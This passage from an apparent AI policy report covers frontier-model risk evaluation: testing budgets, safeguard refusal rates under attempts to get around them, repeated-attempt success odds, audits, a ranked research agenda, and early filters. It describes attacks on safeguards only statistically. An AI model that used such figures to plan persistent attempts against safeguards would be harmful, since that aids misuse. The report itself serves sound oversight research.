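Common reporting would take much less work than any of these studies, because companies already know how many tokens and attempts they allowed. These limits can change the result. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, according to Zorz, so a limit of 50 million would have stopped at least half of its 12 successful runs.

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers don't use standard methods to get the best performance from their models, which makes their results hard to compare. AISI recommends reporting scores across a wide range of budgets, and NTI's working group will study how test conditions affect biology scores. Government institutes from several countries discussed best practice in measurement in Seoul in July, and AISI describes this work as unfinished.

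If companies reported their testing budgets, outsiders could see when a company had concluded that a model was below a threshold after barely testing it, though reporting a small budget would not make it adequate. Companies would have little reason to keep the figure secret.

### Do the safeguards work?

When a company treats a model as dangerous and releases it anyway, public safety depends on the safeguards. Most of the published data about them comes from the companies. For example, OpenAI reports that when it tested attempts to get around cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

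That cuts the share of requests that get through from 41 percent to 8.5 percent, but if each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would still have a 59 percent chance of getting through at least once. A refusal rate on a fixed set of requests doesn't measure the real chance, which could be much lower because OpenAI also monitors accounts, or much higher because attackers learn from failed attempts.

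Anterola and colleagues want audited measurements of safeguards to replace the assumptions in their estimate of cybercrime. They consider the effect of release conditions the least well-supported part of their calculation. An audit could test filters and customer checks, and also examine how quickly the company notices misuse.

Outsiders have begun to measure parts of this. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) introduces an independent public ranking of safeguards and reports a hundredfold gap between frontier models. In October, AISI published a study of whether AI coding agents can rebuild restricted biological tools from published papers. If they can, limiting access to the original tools will protect less than it appears to. AISI also tested open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The method worked, but further training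 could undo it.

Outside tests like these can show whether a determined tester gets through, but not how many customers try or what happens to them afterwards, so they can't replace company records. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* recommends that regulators pay more attention to programs that give trusted users wider access, and to how companies respond to problems after release. The trusted-user programs may be the hardest to judge from outside, because their members are allowed to use abilities that others aren't.

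### Which studies could change a decision?

The studies below are ranked by how much they could change what a company does. This ranking is a judgment. Someone more worried about open-weight models would probably put expert trials first, because access controls cannot protect a model that anyone can download.

| Rank | Proposal | Decision it could change | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Audits of safeguards and access controls | Whether to offer a dangerous model to everyone, to vetted customers or to nobody | Access to models and company records; secrecy |
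| 2 | Trials with experts | Whether a model is below the higher biological thresholds | Skilled staff and participants; secrecy |
| 3 | Regular trials with novices | Whether to keep precautionary protections in biology | Skilled staff, then money |
| 4 | Common reporting of computing budgets | Whether to accept a claim that a model is below a threshold | Secrecy, though there is little need for it |
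| 5 | Ranges with defenders and tests of outside access | How tightly to restrict a model that is already rated Critical | Skilled staff; access to models |
| 6 | Shared expert estimates in biology | Where to set cut-offs | Experts' time; secrecy |

Audits come first because companies already treat their best models as dangerous. In the calculation by Anterola and colleagues, the added harm depends far more on who can use a model than on how often it completes The Last Ones. Access should be measured because the current figures for it are mostly guesses.

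Trials with experts are a higher priority than trials with novices because companies still conclude that their models are below the higher biological thresholds, and a strong result could overturn that conclusion. Another trial with novices would mostly affect protections already in place. Companies and regulators would learn a lot about real attacks from cyber ranges with active defenders, but the results would be unlikely to reverse OpenAI's Critical rating, since the definition of Critical does not mention active defenders.

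Secrecy is a harder obstacle than funding for most of these proposals, particularly in biology. For example, the Frontier Model Forum supported a set of about 1,000 test prompts on bacterial threats, but publication had to wait for a review of whether the material was hazardous.

Resolving some disagreements depends more on making decisions than on doing research. The Frontier Model Forum says developers still need to agree on what counts as "significant" uplift and "state of the art" security, and on how much evidence is needed to show that a model has crossed a threshold. Even if a perfect trial showed that AI raises the success rate by eight percentage points, someone would still have to decide whether that is significant.

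### Building protections before the evidence is complete

The METR essay argues that companies should develop safeguards before trials show that the safeguards are needed. Filters for dangerous biology requests probably took teams of engineers months to build. If a company waits until a trial reveals a serious risk, it will have to rush out untested protections or delay its release.

The essay separates the decision to start building a safeguard from the decision to rely on it. Building early mainly takes engineering time. Switching a safeguard on early also burdens legitimate users, but developers can learn from complaints and attempted attacks, and block fewer harmless requests.

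Suppose a filter costs users $100 million a year in lost work, and would prevent $2 billion a year in expected harm if the model is above the threshold. The filter is worth using if there is more than a 5 percent chance that the model is above it. Few of the tests described so far could lower the probability to 5 percent for a leading model, so with these numbers it makes sense to use the filter before the question is settled.

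Based on the same numbers, companies should keep investigating. A $1.9 million trial with even a 5 percent chance of showing that the filter was unnecessary would save users an expected $5 million a year. But once the filter is in place, the company has less reason to pay for the trial, because users bear most of the cost of leaving the filter on.

Acting too early has other downsides. Scientists may switch to a model with weaker protections and make any dangerous requests there, and a company that restricts its models on weak evidence may find it harder to persuade people later, when the evidence is strong. These risks justify keeping early protections narrow and reviewing them, but give little reason to delay building them.

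The essay also recommends that companies consider in advance which trial results would make a safeguard necessary. It argues that a rise of 15 percentage points, for example, would be easier to interpret now that Active Site has measured how novices perform without AI. A company could commit to such a figure before Active Site repeats its trial, and also say what result would lead it to relax its filters.
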